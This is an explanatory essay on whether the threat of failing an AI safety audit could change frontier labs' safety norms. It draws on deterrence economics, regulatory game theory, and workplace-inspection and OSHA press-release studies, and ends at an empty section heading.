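# Do Audits Make AI Labs Safer? How the Cost of Failing One Could Change Safety Norms

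## The claim that audits make AI labs safer, and what it means

In an AI audit, outsiders with access to non-public information check whether an AI company's claims about its models are true and whether its practices meet a standard. Most of the debate concerns the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People in the field call these companies labs, and laws call them frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

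An audit's most obvious use is to find problems, but it might also change how a lab behaves before any auditor arrives. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and dangerous capabilities, suggested this in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023). It wrote that a lab expecting an audit, with possible financial, reputational or other consequences for failing, "might be more incentivised to instill stronger safety norms". The lab might also take more care in training and deploying new systems. Apollo added that the mere existence of auditors may already increase safety slightly.

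Apollo hedged this claim, offered no evidence for it, and listed it among a dozen or so general ways audits might help. Apollo also hoped to work as an auditor, so it had an interest in the answer. It was frank, though, about how audits could fail, and one of the failures it described makes it debatable whether audits would make labs more or less safe. A lab might do less safety work of its own because it counts on auditors to catch the problems, and might then use the auditors as a legal shield after an accident.

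Apollo also thought that auditors need the backing of regulators. In 2023 auditors could only make recommendations, and the labs decided whether to follow them. Apollo wanted regulators to be able to enforce safety standards based on auditors' findings, and wrote that if findings lead to no action, "there is not much point in doing audits". This is somewhat at odds with the idea that auditors help just by existing. Both can be true only if auditors without legal backing have a small effect, which is roughly what "slightly" implies.

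### Compliance, preparation and norms

A lab that expects an audit could change in quite different ways, and Apollo's wording runs them together.

A lab can comply with a rule whatever its staff think of it. California, New York and Illinois all have laws that require labs to report critical safety incidents to state officials, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives a lab 72 hours to report once it has good reason to believe that such an incident has occurred. An auditor can confirm that the lab complied by checking the dates on the documents.

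A lab could prepare for the audit. Suppose it learns which questions an auditor will use to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and trains the model to refuse those questions. The model passes, but someone who words the request differently still gets an answer. Apollo discusses this problem as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it, and suggests that auditors keep some of their tests secret. Preparation can also do good. A lab that goes through its access records a month before a security audit may find a hole and close it, though the lasting benefit may depend on whether anyone checks again the month after.

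Or it could hold a safety norm, a shared expectation about what is safe enough, which people follow even when no one is checking. For example, an engineer might see a strange test result late in a training run and stop the run to investigate, even though no rule requires it and no auditor would have known. The engineer's colleagues accept the delay as normal. Such norms are part of a lab's safety culture, the wider set of priorities and habits that determine how the lab weighs safety against cost and speed.

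A written policy isn't necessarily a norm. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its policy on raising concerns, which protects employees who speak up about AI safety, but only the staff know whether people feel free to use it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, gives Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable scores for quality but says Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

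Apollo hoped for a change in norms, which is the hardest of these changes to bring about by threat, because a threat depends on checking and norms govern what people do when nobody checks. A threat would therefore have to change norms indirectly. Perhaps managers who fear a bad audit hire more safety staff, set up routines and promote the people who follow them, until the routines become the ordinary way of working. But the lab might just get very good at audits, in which case its results would improve every year while its norms stayed the same.

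### What auditors can examine

Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* details the chain of causes from a lab's decisions to its models' effects on the world, and sorts audits into five categories by which part of the chain they address. The first two columns below follow those categories. The last adds roughly what an outsider could learn without the lab's help.

| Kind of audit | What the auditor examines | What outsiders can see anyway |
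|---|---|---|
| AI system evaluation | What a model can do and tends to do, through tests of its behaviour and study of its inner workings | The behaviour of released models |
| Training design | Training data, the amount of computing power, and the plan for the training run | Very little, unless the lab publishes it |
| Deployment | Who may use a model, and with what tools or internet access | The terms of a public release, but rarely how staff use a model internally |
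| Security | Protection against theft, leaks and misuse | Weaknesses that researchers or attackers happen to find |
| Governance | How the lab makes decisions, and who can stop them | Published policies and the accounts of former employees |

Apollo's claim covers both training and deployment, and training is much harder to observe. Once a model is released, anyone with an account can question it thousands of times, compare it with its rivals and notice when it changes. But Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors should also look inside the model, since tests of inputs and outputs show what it does but not why. Behavioural tests also cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, though they can reveal one.

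A lab trains its models on its own computers, before there is any product to test. People at the lab decide which data to leave out, whether a worrying result is reason enough to stop, and how much time the safety team gets. Evidence of these decisions is in internal records and in what staff remember, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to training processes, records of how the lab allocates computing power, and governance documents, and to be able to interview employees.

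Even then, an auditor depends on what the lab hands over. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and they could rule out serious deception only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. They also point out that a model can cause harm without ever reaching the public, for instance if the lab uses it internally or someone steals it.

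A lab that wants to pass an audit has the most reason to improve what the auditor can see. If audits do make labs more careful, that care would therefore probably appear first in released products, and later or to a lesser extent in training.

### Specific and general deterrence

Researchers who study regulation distinguish two ways enforcement can change behaviour. Specific deterrence is the change in an organisation after inspectors have visited it or a regulator has penalised it. General deterrence is the change in an organisation because inspectors might come, or because it has seen others penalised. Earnhart, who studied polluting facilities, similarly separates actual interventions at a facility from the threat of one. For example, a factory that buys a guard for its saw after a fine is responding to specific deterrence, while a nearby factory that buys one after hearing about the fine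 is responding to general deterrence.

Apollo's claim is mainly about general deterrence, because the prospect of an audit is supposed to change a lab's behavior before an auditor has found anything. After the first year of annual audits, each lab would also have a past audit to remember, so it would be harder to separate general deterrence from the effect of that experience. And until some lab has failed an audit and been penalized, the others have only the threat to respond to, with no example to learn from.

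The distinction matters because the evidence for general deterrence is weaker. A 2016 review of workplace safety research, led by Emile Tompa of the Institute for Work & Health and reported in the trade magazine EHS Today, found that inspections with penalties reduce injuries. The evidence on the threat of inspection alone ranged from limited to mixed, according to ISHN, another trade magazine.

To study how news of a penalty spreads, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, picked eight serious cases that the US Environmental Protection Agency had announced in 2000, then telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 firms in the same industries and states. Only 42% recognised the case from their own industry, although 89% could recall a fine against some other company. Some 63% said they had at some point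 acted after hearing of a penalty elsewhere, most often by reviewing their existing programmes (57%). Fewer had bought equipment (32%) or changed staff training (23%). These answers are self-reported, so they probably make the firms look slightly better than they were.

Oddly, firms that thought they were more likely to be caught and fined were no more likely to have acted. Of the managers who guessed at the fine in their industry's case, 68% guessed too low by a factor of about ten. They were plainly not weighing the cost of a penalty against the cost of compliance. Thornton and colleagues concluded that most firms already complied for other reasons, including a sense of duty and concern for their reputation. News of a penalty reminded them to check that their routines still worked, and reassured them that competitors who cheated would get caught.

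In an earlier study, *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004) interviewed managers in electroplating and chemical firms. The overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement, which they call implicit general deterrence, mattered most in these firms, far more than a firm's own penalties or news of other firms' penalties.

This is encouraging for Apollo's claim in one way, because if enforcement supports people who already want to be careful, audits could shape norms without relying on fear alone. But the firms in these studies had lived with environmental regulation for decades, and labs have no comparable history that would make them see punishment as a given. Gunningham and colleagues also found that small and medium-sized firms worried much more than large ones about every kind of deterrence, and the leading labs are large.

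### Measuring safety culture

Testing a claim about norms requires a way to measure them. Hospitals have long done this, mostly with staff surveys, interviews and counts of incident reports, and the results do not always agree. *Exploring Safety Culture in the ICU of a Large Acute Teaching Hospital*, for example, reports that 98% of survey respondents in one intensive care unit rated safety as good or better. Yet 48% had not filed an incident report in the previous year, and of the 18 who wrote a comment, 17 complained or suggested a change, most often about staffing. Interviewers can ask about such a mismatch, but they reach fewer people, and some of those people will say what they think management wants to hear.

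Incident reports are the easiest of these measures to misread. Someone has to be willing to report an event, so a rise in reports can mean either more danger or more willingness to report it. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analysed nearly six million reports from English hospitals. The national system received about 67,000 reports between 2003 and 2005, and by 2013 it was receiving more than a million a year. Reports increased because the system had spread and staff had started to use it, not because hospitals had become many times more dangerous.

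Howell and colleagues also compared hospitals. Reporting was higher where staff said their hospital encouraged it, kept reports confidential and told people what had changed as a result. It was lower where staff said the hospital punished those involved. About 70% of reports described incidents that had harmed no one. A rise in reporting can therefore be a good sign, because staff are less afraid to speak and the hospital learns about weaknesses before a patient gets hurt. But the correlations were weak (0.26 at best), and reporting rates had no clear link with overall mortality. Howell and colleagues advised against using the rates to judge a hospital's safety, which the English regulator was doing at the time.

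More reports can also be a bad sign. *Patient Safety Culture and Its Work-Related Predictors Among Hemodialysis Nurses in Jeddah* found that nurses who had reported more than 21 events were less likely to give their safety culture a good rating than those who had reported none. A rise in reports is most reassuring when the additional reports are of near misses and the number of people harmed stays level or falls.

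Outsiders know much less about culture at AI labs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades labs' safety frameworks, the documents in which they publish their rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. It gives xAI 50% for risk culture, crediting the company's plan to survey its employees, but that survey asks for their forecasts of AI progress. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, runs an anonymous survey of employees at six labs and has said that it will not compare or rank the companies.

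The new reporting laws won't fill the gap either. In the Illinois act, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require that harm has already happened, so a rise in those reports is very unlikely to be a good sign. Most near misses will go unreported outside the labs unless auditors ask about them.

Illinois was the first US state to mandate independent audits of AI labs, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028. So nobody can yet compare American labs before and after compulsory audits. But factories, hospitals and nuclear plants have had outside checks for decades, long enough for researchers to see what changed and whether the changes lasted.

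## How the cost of failing an audit could change a lab's decisions

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) gives a simple economic account of how a threat changes behaviour. It assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money some other way. On this view, criminals have much the same motives as other people but different costs and benefits. A higher chance of conviction or a heavier punishment lowers the expected gain from an offence, so fewer people commit it.

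Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, explains how economists model polluting companies' decisions about whether to comply with regulations. In the basic model, inspectors visit at random and fine every violator they find. A company complies if doing so costs no more than the chance of an inspection multiplied by the fine. With a one-in-ten chance of inspection and a $1 million fine, it would spend up to $100,000 on complying.

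AI audits are less clear-cut, since an auditor can pass a careless lab or fail a careful one. What matters to the lab is how much a safety step would improve its chances. Suppose it is deciding whether to spend another month testing a model before release. Let C be the cost of that month, less any benefit the lab would get from it anyway. Let p be the chance of an audit and L the lab's total loss if it fails one. The chance of failing is q0 without the extra month and q1 with it. Skipping the month costs the lab p × q0 × L on average, and taking it costs C + p × q1 × L. So the lab takes the step if

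p(q0 − q1)L > C

In an invented example, an audit is certain (p = 1), and the extra month costs $200 million and cuts the chance of failing from 40% to 10%. If failing costs $5 million, the month saves the lab $1.5 million on average, so the lab skips it. If failing costs $1 billion, the month saves $300 million on average and is worth taking. The lab breaks even if failing costs about $667 million.

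Even a $1 billion loss from failing an audit doesn't give the lab enough reason to spend a month on extra testing if it has only a 50% chance of being audited, because the testing then reduces its expected loss by only $150 million. If an audit is certain but the auditor can barely detect the improvement, so that testing cuts the chance of failing only from 40% to 35%, the reduction is just $50 million, which is also too little. An auditor who failed labs at random would give them no reason to improve, however large the loss.

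For someone indifferent to risk, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the punishment. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts usually think the chance matters more, which in this model implies that offenders like taking risks. If audits are compulsory and annual, though, every lab is certain to be audited, so a regulator can only change the size of the loss and the quality of the audit.

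The loss should also grow with the seriousness of the failure. Heyes points out that once a company has decided to break a rule, how serious the violation is depends on how fast the penalty rises. A lab that expects to fail, and would lose the same amount however badly it failed, has no reason to keep the failure small.

### What a lab could lose

Fines are the most visible part of L but perhaps not the largest, since the fines in American AI laws are small compared with the revenue of the biggest labs. Heyes notes that customers, investors and employees can also put pressure on a polluter, and these groups matter to a lab too.

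A bank or a government department could make a clean audit a condition of buying access to a model. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models customer pressure as a game in which AI companies choose between a safe product, which costs more to make, and an unsafe one. Journalists monitor the companies and tell users what they find, and users then decide whether to adopt the product. The threat of losing users depends on whether they have a better alternative, so if every lab failed the same audit, each might lose few customers.

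Insurers could charge a lab more after a failed audit, or refuse to cover it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed when insurance makes people more careful. If an insurer can easily verify a precaution, such as a safety device, it will base the premium on whether the precaution is taken. But if it can't tell how well an electric utility trains the operators of its nuclear plant, the utility has less reason to train them once it is insured. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, reached the same conclusion about insurance that the law requires. Much of a lab's safety work is closer to training operators than to installing devices, so insurers would struggle to judge it by themselves, but they could use a good audit to get the information they need.

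Labs often need to raise money because they pay for computing power long before it brings in revenue. A bad audit just before a funding round could lower the price investors will pay for a lab's shares. It could also make researchers who care about safety harder to hire and keep, since they can usually find work at a rival lab, and losing a few senior people may hurt a lab more than a fine would.

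The largest loss would probably come from delay. A regulator or a contract with a big customer could hold a model back until the lab fixes the problems the auditor found. If the model would have earned $10 million a day, a 100-day delay would cost the lab $1 billion, minus any spending that customers only postpone. The lab would lose less if it could keep using the model internally during the delay.

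Most of these losses depend on publicity. If the auditor's report goes only to the lab and the regulator, customers, investors and recruits can't react to it, and L shrinks to the cost of whatever the regulator does. Any estimate of L is a guess until a lab publicly fails an audit.

### Rivals and the cost of being careful

C depends on what other labs do. Suppose testing accounts for $50 million of the $200 million in the example, and the other $150 million is business the lab would lose to a rival that releases first. If the law requires every lab to do the same testing, much of that $150 million disappears, because no rival can get ahead by skipping the tests. If all of it disappeared, C would be $50 million, and the lab would take the step if failing cost it more than about $167 million.

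A common duty removes only part of the disadvantage. Some competitors may be in countries where the law doesn't apply. Labs also compete to develop the next model, and a lab that evades the rule can start on it sooner. The duty therefore helps only to the extent that each lab believes the others will comply.

Unlike the cost of failing an audit, the auditor's fees, the staff time and the disclosure of information are the same whether or not the lab took the extra month, so they don't affect that choice. A $10 million audit bill gives the lab a reason to be safer only if part of the bill grows with the number of problems.

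The cost of failing matters a great deal when audits are voluntary. A lab that has a 40% chance of failing and would lose $1 billion if it did saves $400 million on average, plus the audit fee, by declining. It will probably decline unless customers or insurers treat a refusal as a bad sign. A fixed fee is also a heavier burden for a small developer than for a large one, regardless of how safe either is.

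### Formal models of AI regulation

The companies that build products on a lab's models also affect safety, and a rule can cover the lab, these companies or both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this choice as a game between a general-purpose developer and a specialist. The developer builds a model to some level of safety, then the specialist adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. They agree in advance how to share the revenue. In the simplest version, revenue rises with the safety of the finished product. Each company pays for its own safety work, and the cost grows with the square of the improvement. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company, and the companies either comply or leave the market.

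Suppose the regulator sets a minimum safety level only for the specialist, slightly below what the two would have reached without a rule. The developer knows the specialist must reach the minimum, so it can cut its own safety work and leave the specialist to make up the difference. The product then only meets the legal minimum, so the rule has made it less safe.

If the companies split revenue equally and every constant in the game is 1, they reach a safety level of 0.5 without regulation, and each contributes half of it. If the specialist faces a minimum of 0.4, the developer contributes nothing and the product's safety falls to 0.4. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the game, as long as both companies get a share of the revenue, there is always some weak minimum that makes the product less safe than it would be without regulation.

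Rules for both companies can have the opposite effect. In the same example, a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist doubles the product's safety and raises each company's earnings from about 0.19 to 0.25. Without the rule, the companies could promise each other the extra work, but the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. The rule lets them commit to the extra work, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies call for regulation.

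*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no backfiring in a different game, where one AI provider sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that run a customer chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer model. But bargaining leaves it with only part of the value it creates, so it may invest too little.

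In this game, setting a minimum level of safety for the provider or the agencies never lowers total investment in safety. Higher fines for accidents increase investment, though they reduce profits and may slow adoption. Subsidies also increase investment, at public expense. Very strict rules could drive the provider out of the market. Laufer and colleagues reached a different result, which Tsoy attributes to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. So it isn't clear that weak rules would backfire in practice, but auditing only the companies that use a lab's models looks risky.

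Both games have a single AI developer, so they can't show what happens in a race between labs. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that audits are properly designed and fines are large enough, which is the most doubtful assumption for AI labs.

### Why a bigger penalty might not buy more safety

A company can't lose more than it has. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage, and who therefore treats the accident as if it cost only $30,000. Similarly, a utility with assets of $100 million might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. People in this position also have less reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go toward damage the person couldn't have paid for anyway. Large companies can deliberately limit what they could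 lose by moving a risky activity into a subsidiary with few assets, and Heyes cites evidence that some American companies do.

An AI catastrophe could do more damage than any lab is worth, so the prospect of paying for it afterwards may be a weak incentive. Audits partly avoid this problem because a lab that fails one loses money whether or not a catastrophe happens. The prospect of losing $1 billion by failing an audit can justify a $200 million precaution, even if the catastrophe would cost trillions. Shavell found something similar in negligence law, where a company that takes proper care owes nothing after an accident. Companies therefore need fewer assets to have an incentive to take full care than they would if they had to pay for every accident. Still, a lab that is about to run out of money has little to lose from failing an audit.

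A higher penalty for failing can also lead a lab to prepare its model for the audit instead of making it safer. Suppose the lab in the example could spend $20 million on learning the auditor's tests and training its model to do well on them, and that this would cut its chance of failing from 40% to 15%. With $1 billion at stake, that reduction is worth $250 million. The extra month of testing would then cut the chance of failing only from 15% to 10%, which is worth $50 million, so the lab would no longer do it.

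The same problem could arise with other inspectors. Heyes suggests that a polluting company might set up clean but useless areas in its plant for inspectors to look at. In his model, more thorough inspections lead companies to make their plants easier to inspect, whereas more frequent inspections lead companies to make them harder to inspect and may even increase pollution. This suggests that one thorough audit of a lab might be better than several shallow ones.

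Even an honest lab will shift its effort toward what an audit measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers whose employer can measure only some of their tasks. If the tasks compete for a worker's attention, paying for the measured ones takes effort away from the others. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

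Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when good measures of some of the work exist. At a lab, the measured task might be running standard tests for dangerous capabilities, and the unmeasured one might be looking for dangers nobody has thought of yet. If the unmeasured task matters more, a very high cost of failing could make the lab less safe overall. As a partial remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A lab could have one team prepare for audits and protect the time of researchers doing more open-ended work.

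A small penalty can create its own problem by replacing a sense of obligation with a price. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind when they were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began to fine parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for being at least ten minutes late, while the other four had no fine. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

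| Average number of late parents per centre, per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never had one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

When day-care centers began fining parents for picking up their children late, lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fine was removed. One explanation Gneezy and Rustichini offer is that parents hadn't known what would happen if they were late too often, and learned from the fine that the worst penalty was 10 shekels. They add that a very large fine would probably have worked, so the study is mainly a warning about small ones. A lab that might otherwise have worried about a worse penalty could similarly conclude from a $5 million fine that safety failures are cheap. Managers may react as the parents did. *Certainty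 of Punishment* cites studies in which explicit threats and coercive enforcement reduced compliance with environmental rules.

### Why companies often comply anyway

Even when penalties were weak, polluting companies often complied more than the penalties seemed to justify. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after the economist Winston Harrington, who drew attention to it in 1988. In Connecticut, according to figures that Heyes takes from Harrington, regulators issued about 800 notices of violation in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases. The average penalty was $221, or about $6 per notice, yet companies complied most of the time.

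Harrington's own explanation was that companies think about future inspections as well as the next fine. A regulator can sort them into a lenient group and a strict group, move violators into the strict one, and move them back if they comply. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested this with 114 students. In the strict group, students faced a 50% chance of inspection and a fine of 300 experimental dollars, so breaking the rule cost them 150 on average. In one version, complying cost 200, so anyone thinking only of the current round would have broken the rule. But a student who passed an inspection had a 90% chance of returning to the lenient group, where inspections were rarer and the fine was 50.

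Students in the strict group complied 63% of the time, compared with 11% in the lenient group. The theory predicted 100% and 0%, so they responded in the predicted direction but less sharply. A regulator limited to small fines could use the same method on AI labs, by auditing a lab more often and more deeply after it fails. But the method may only work while the lab is being watched closely.

Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory Dealing*, suggest instead that regulators overlook some violations in exchange for compliance elsewhere. For example, a company might face two rules that each cost 15 to obey and carry a maximum fine of 10. If the regulator punishes every violation, the company breaks both rules and pays 20. If the regulator offers to ignore one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the company accepts and pays 15.

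The paradox may also be smaller than it looks. Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, found that minor violations in Norway were common and rarely punished. Serious violations were less common, and companies faced a credible threat of harsh punishment for them. On this evidence, ordinary deterrence explains much of the companies' behaviour, and the low average penalty is misleading because it combines minor violations with serious ones.

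A single penalty can also change what other companies expect. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, estimated that one fine for water pollution reduced violations across a US state by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on other plants was almost as strong as on the fined plant. The size of the fine alone can't easily explain this, and the other plants more likely concluded that the regulator was serious. If labs react in the same way, what happens to the first lab that fails an audit will strongly affect how the others behave.

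Companies seem to comply to some extent even without the threat of a penalty. Heyes notes that, by economists' estimates, companies would still report some of their own violations honestly without enforcement. This honesty matters at a lab because auditors rely on what staff tell them, and the threat of a badly designed penalty could reduce it.

### From a threat to a norm

Fear of a bad audit might lead a lab to hire safety staff and set up routines. But for its care to become a norm, the safety staff would need, among other things, influence over the lab's decisions, including which models it releases and when.

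The lab would also have to write down how it tests models and who must approve the results, so that the work no longer depended on one careful person. Managers would have to answer for whether their teams follow the procedures, because penalties fall on the company while employees do the work. Heyes notes that penalising shareholders helps only if they can influence what employees do. Staff would also have to follow the procedures when no audit was due.

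The process could stall at any point, and evidence from inside the lab would be needed to tell.

| Step | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff gain standing | They delay or change a release, and executives accept the cost | The lab hires more of them, but they mostly write documents for auditors |
| The lab writes down its routines | Dated records show the same tests all year, including on models that auditors don't examine | Testing and paperwork bunch up just before each audit |
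| Managers answer for safety | A manager who skips the routines loses pay or authority, even if nothing goes wrong | Only the audit result affects managers' pay |
| Staff follow the routines unprompted | Surprise visits find the same practices as announced ones, and the practices survive a gap in audits | Standards slip once the auditors leave |

The third step is the easiest to get wrong. Like Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers, managers whose bonuses depend on the audit result will work on passing the audit rather than on safety. Giving safety staff more power could also lead engineers to treat safety as someone else's job, much as Apollo feared labs would leave it to auditors.

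The last step is the real test of a norm, but it is the hardest to run because somebody has to reduce the threat and watch what happens. Gneezy and Rustichini did this when they removed a fine for parents who picked their children up late from daycare. Parents didn't become punctual again, at least in the following four weeks. So a lab that starts to think it can pay to neglect safety may not return to its old habits when the rules change.

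## Inspections of American workplaces and hospitals

About half of American workplace inspections follow a complaint or an accident, which makes it hard to tell what inspections achieve. Inspected workplaces tend to be more dangerous than others, so a simple comparison between the two would make inspections look harmful. Comparing the same workplace before and after an inspection overstates the benefit when the inspection follows a spike in injuries, because injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone inspects.

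### A lottery in California

Cal/OSHA, which regulates workplace safety in California, gave researchers a way around both problems by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection from 1996 to 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared these workplaces with similar ones that weren't inspected. Because the selection was random, the inspected workplaces should have been no more dangerous beforehand than the others. If they then had fewer injuries, the inspections were probably the reason.

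The researchers compared 409 inspected firms with 409 uninspected ones, all with a single site and at least ten employees. They matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one in the same industry and region, as close in size as they could find. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) explained that the team measured injuries by counting workers' compensation claims, because an inspection gives a firm no new reason to record those differently. Inspectors often make a company keep better injury logs, so the number of logged injuries can rise even as the workplace gets safer. After the federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large factories for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled.

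Inspected firms later had 9.4% fewer injuries than their partners, and their injuries cost 26% less. The decline in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

The team also checked whether inspections harmed the firms, because critics say OSHA kills jobs. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had disappeared, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimated effect on employment was a 2.7% increase (95% confidence interval −0.5% to 5.8%), so large job losses are unlikely. The effect on sales is less certain, because an 8% loss would also fit the data.

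Levine estimated that one inspection saved a firm and its insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. Most of that figure is based on a survey in which executives guessed at the indirect costs of injuries, such as lost production. If even part of the estimate is right, some of these firms had been skipping precautions that would have saved them money. In the simple economic model, a firm would already have taken those precautions. So the inspectors may have helped by pointing out hazards as much as by threatening fines.

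The comparison wasn't fully random, because the researchers didn't have a list of the firms that had entered the lottery and lost. They had to pick similar firms from all those that Cal/OSHA hadn't inspected. A US Department of Labor review rated the evidence as moderate for this reason, although it found that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that used a proper lottery to choose which workplaces to list for inspection. The study covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, most of them with two to four times the national injury rate. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports a smaller effect than in California. Being put on the inspection list cut injuries that kept someone off work by 3%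 over that year and the next three. Inspectors never visited about a fifth of the listed workplaces. Among those they did visit, the cut was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). It may also be slightly low, because inspectors visited 24% of the unlisted workplaces within three years.

The two studies' results are not fully consistent. In California the cost of injuries fell by much more than their number, which suggests that inspections mainly prevented serious injuries. If so, the federal study, which counted only fairly serious injuries, should have found an effect larger than 9.4%. Inspections probably do prevent injuries, but 4% looks like a safer estimate of the reduction than 9%. Even a 4% reduction is good value, since a federal inspection cost OSHA about $3,400.

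Both studies are about specific deterrence. Neither could measure the effect of the threat of inspection, because the firms that were not inspected had faced the same threat as those that were.

### Press releases about fines

In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Only about 1% of inspections led to fines that large. The releases were blunt and went to local newspapers and trade magazines. A month earlier, an office that already had such a rule had publicised a $73,275 fine at a poultry plant in Georgia. The office suggested that the plant had not made safety part of its culture, and listed hazards such as missing guardrails. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

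A company fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, except that the first is more likely to be reported in the newspaper. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this difference to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine. OSHA hadn't disclosed its threshold for publicity, so companies couldn't try to stay just below it. Johnson then examined what inspectors found over the next three years at other nearby workplaces in the same sector.

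OSHA's offices followed the rule loosely. A fine above the threshold was only 24 percentage points more likely to lead to a press release than one just below it. Workplaces within five kilometres of one fined above the threshold then had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection than those near one fined just below it. If press releases caused that whole difference, each one prevented about 1.7 violations per inspection (0.40 ÷ 0.24), or 73% of the average of 2.3. The online appendix to Johnson's paper also gives estimates for larger areas.

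| Workplaces in the same sector within | Average violations per inspection in the comparison group | Reduction after a press release |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 2.3 | 1.68 (73%) |
| 10 km | 2.3 | 0.84 (about 37%) |
| 25 km | 2.2 | 0.81 (about 37%) |
| 50 km | 2.2 | 0.66 (about 30%) |

The improvement appeared within six months and lasted at least three years. Neighbouring workplaces also had fewer injuries, so the improvement was not limited to their paperwork. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

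That number is striking but uncertain. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), put it at 40 or more, counting only workplaces within five kilometres that OSHA went on to inspect, so the estimate depends heavily on how many workplaces one assumes the message reached. The 73% is also imprecise, and a fall of about 20% would fit the data too. It is harder to doubt that there is some effect. In the draft, Johnson tried a series of made-up thresholds and found no effect at any of them. The result also held for inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, which matters because safer workplaces have fewer accidents and so attract fewer unplanned inspections.

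Managers seem to have worried more about their own staff than about OSHA. A press release cut violations within ten kilometres by about 1.8 per inspection where unions were relatively common, but made no difference where they were rare. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity helps workers with bargaining power demand safer conditions or higher pay. Customers can react as well. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Matthew Johnson on Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson says Starbucks dropped a supplier after a press release. He also mentions a chief executive who told the head of OSHA that fines didn't matter but a press release was something to dread.

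The neighbours also cut their violations of rules the publicised company had obeyed as much as their violations of rules it had broken. This looks more like the general increase in care that Apollo hoped audits would bring about than like preparation for a test. The evidence on the publicised companies themselves is thinner. They appear to have improved more than companies with similar fines and no press release, but there were few of them, and the result is no longer significant when Johnson leaves out inspections that followed complaints or accidents.

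Of all the evidence on general deterrence, this comes closest to Apollo's claim, because the neighbours changed their behaviour before anyone had inspected them. Some of the conditions also hold for AI labs, which are few in number, are in the same business and follow news about each other closely. Few of their researchers belong to a union, but being able to find work elsewhere also gives them bargaining power. However, OSHA's press releases reported large fines for serious violations. A cautious audit report with mixed findings would give a newspaper much less to print, and might give a lab's staff less to complain about.

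### Inspections with and without penalties

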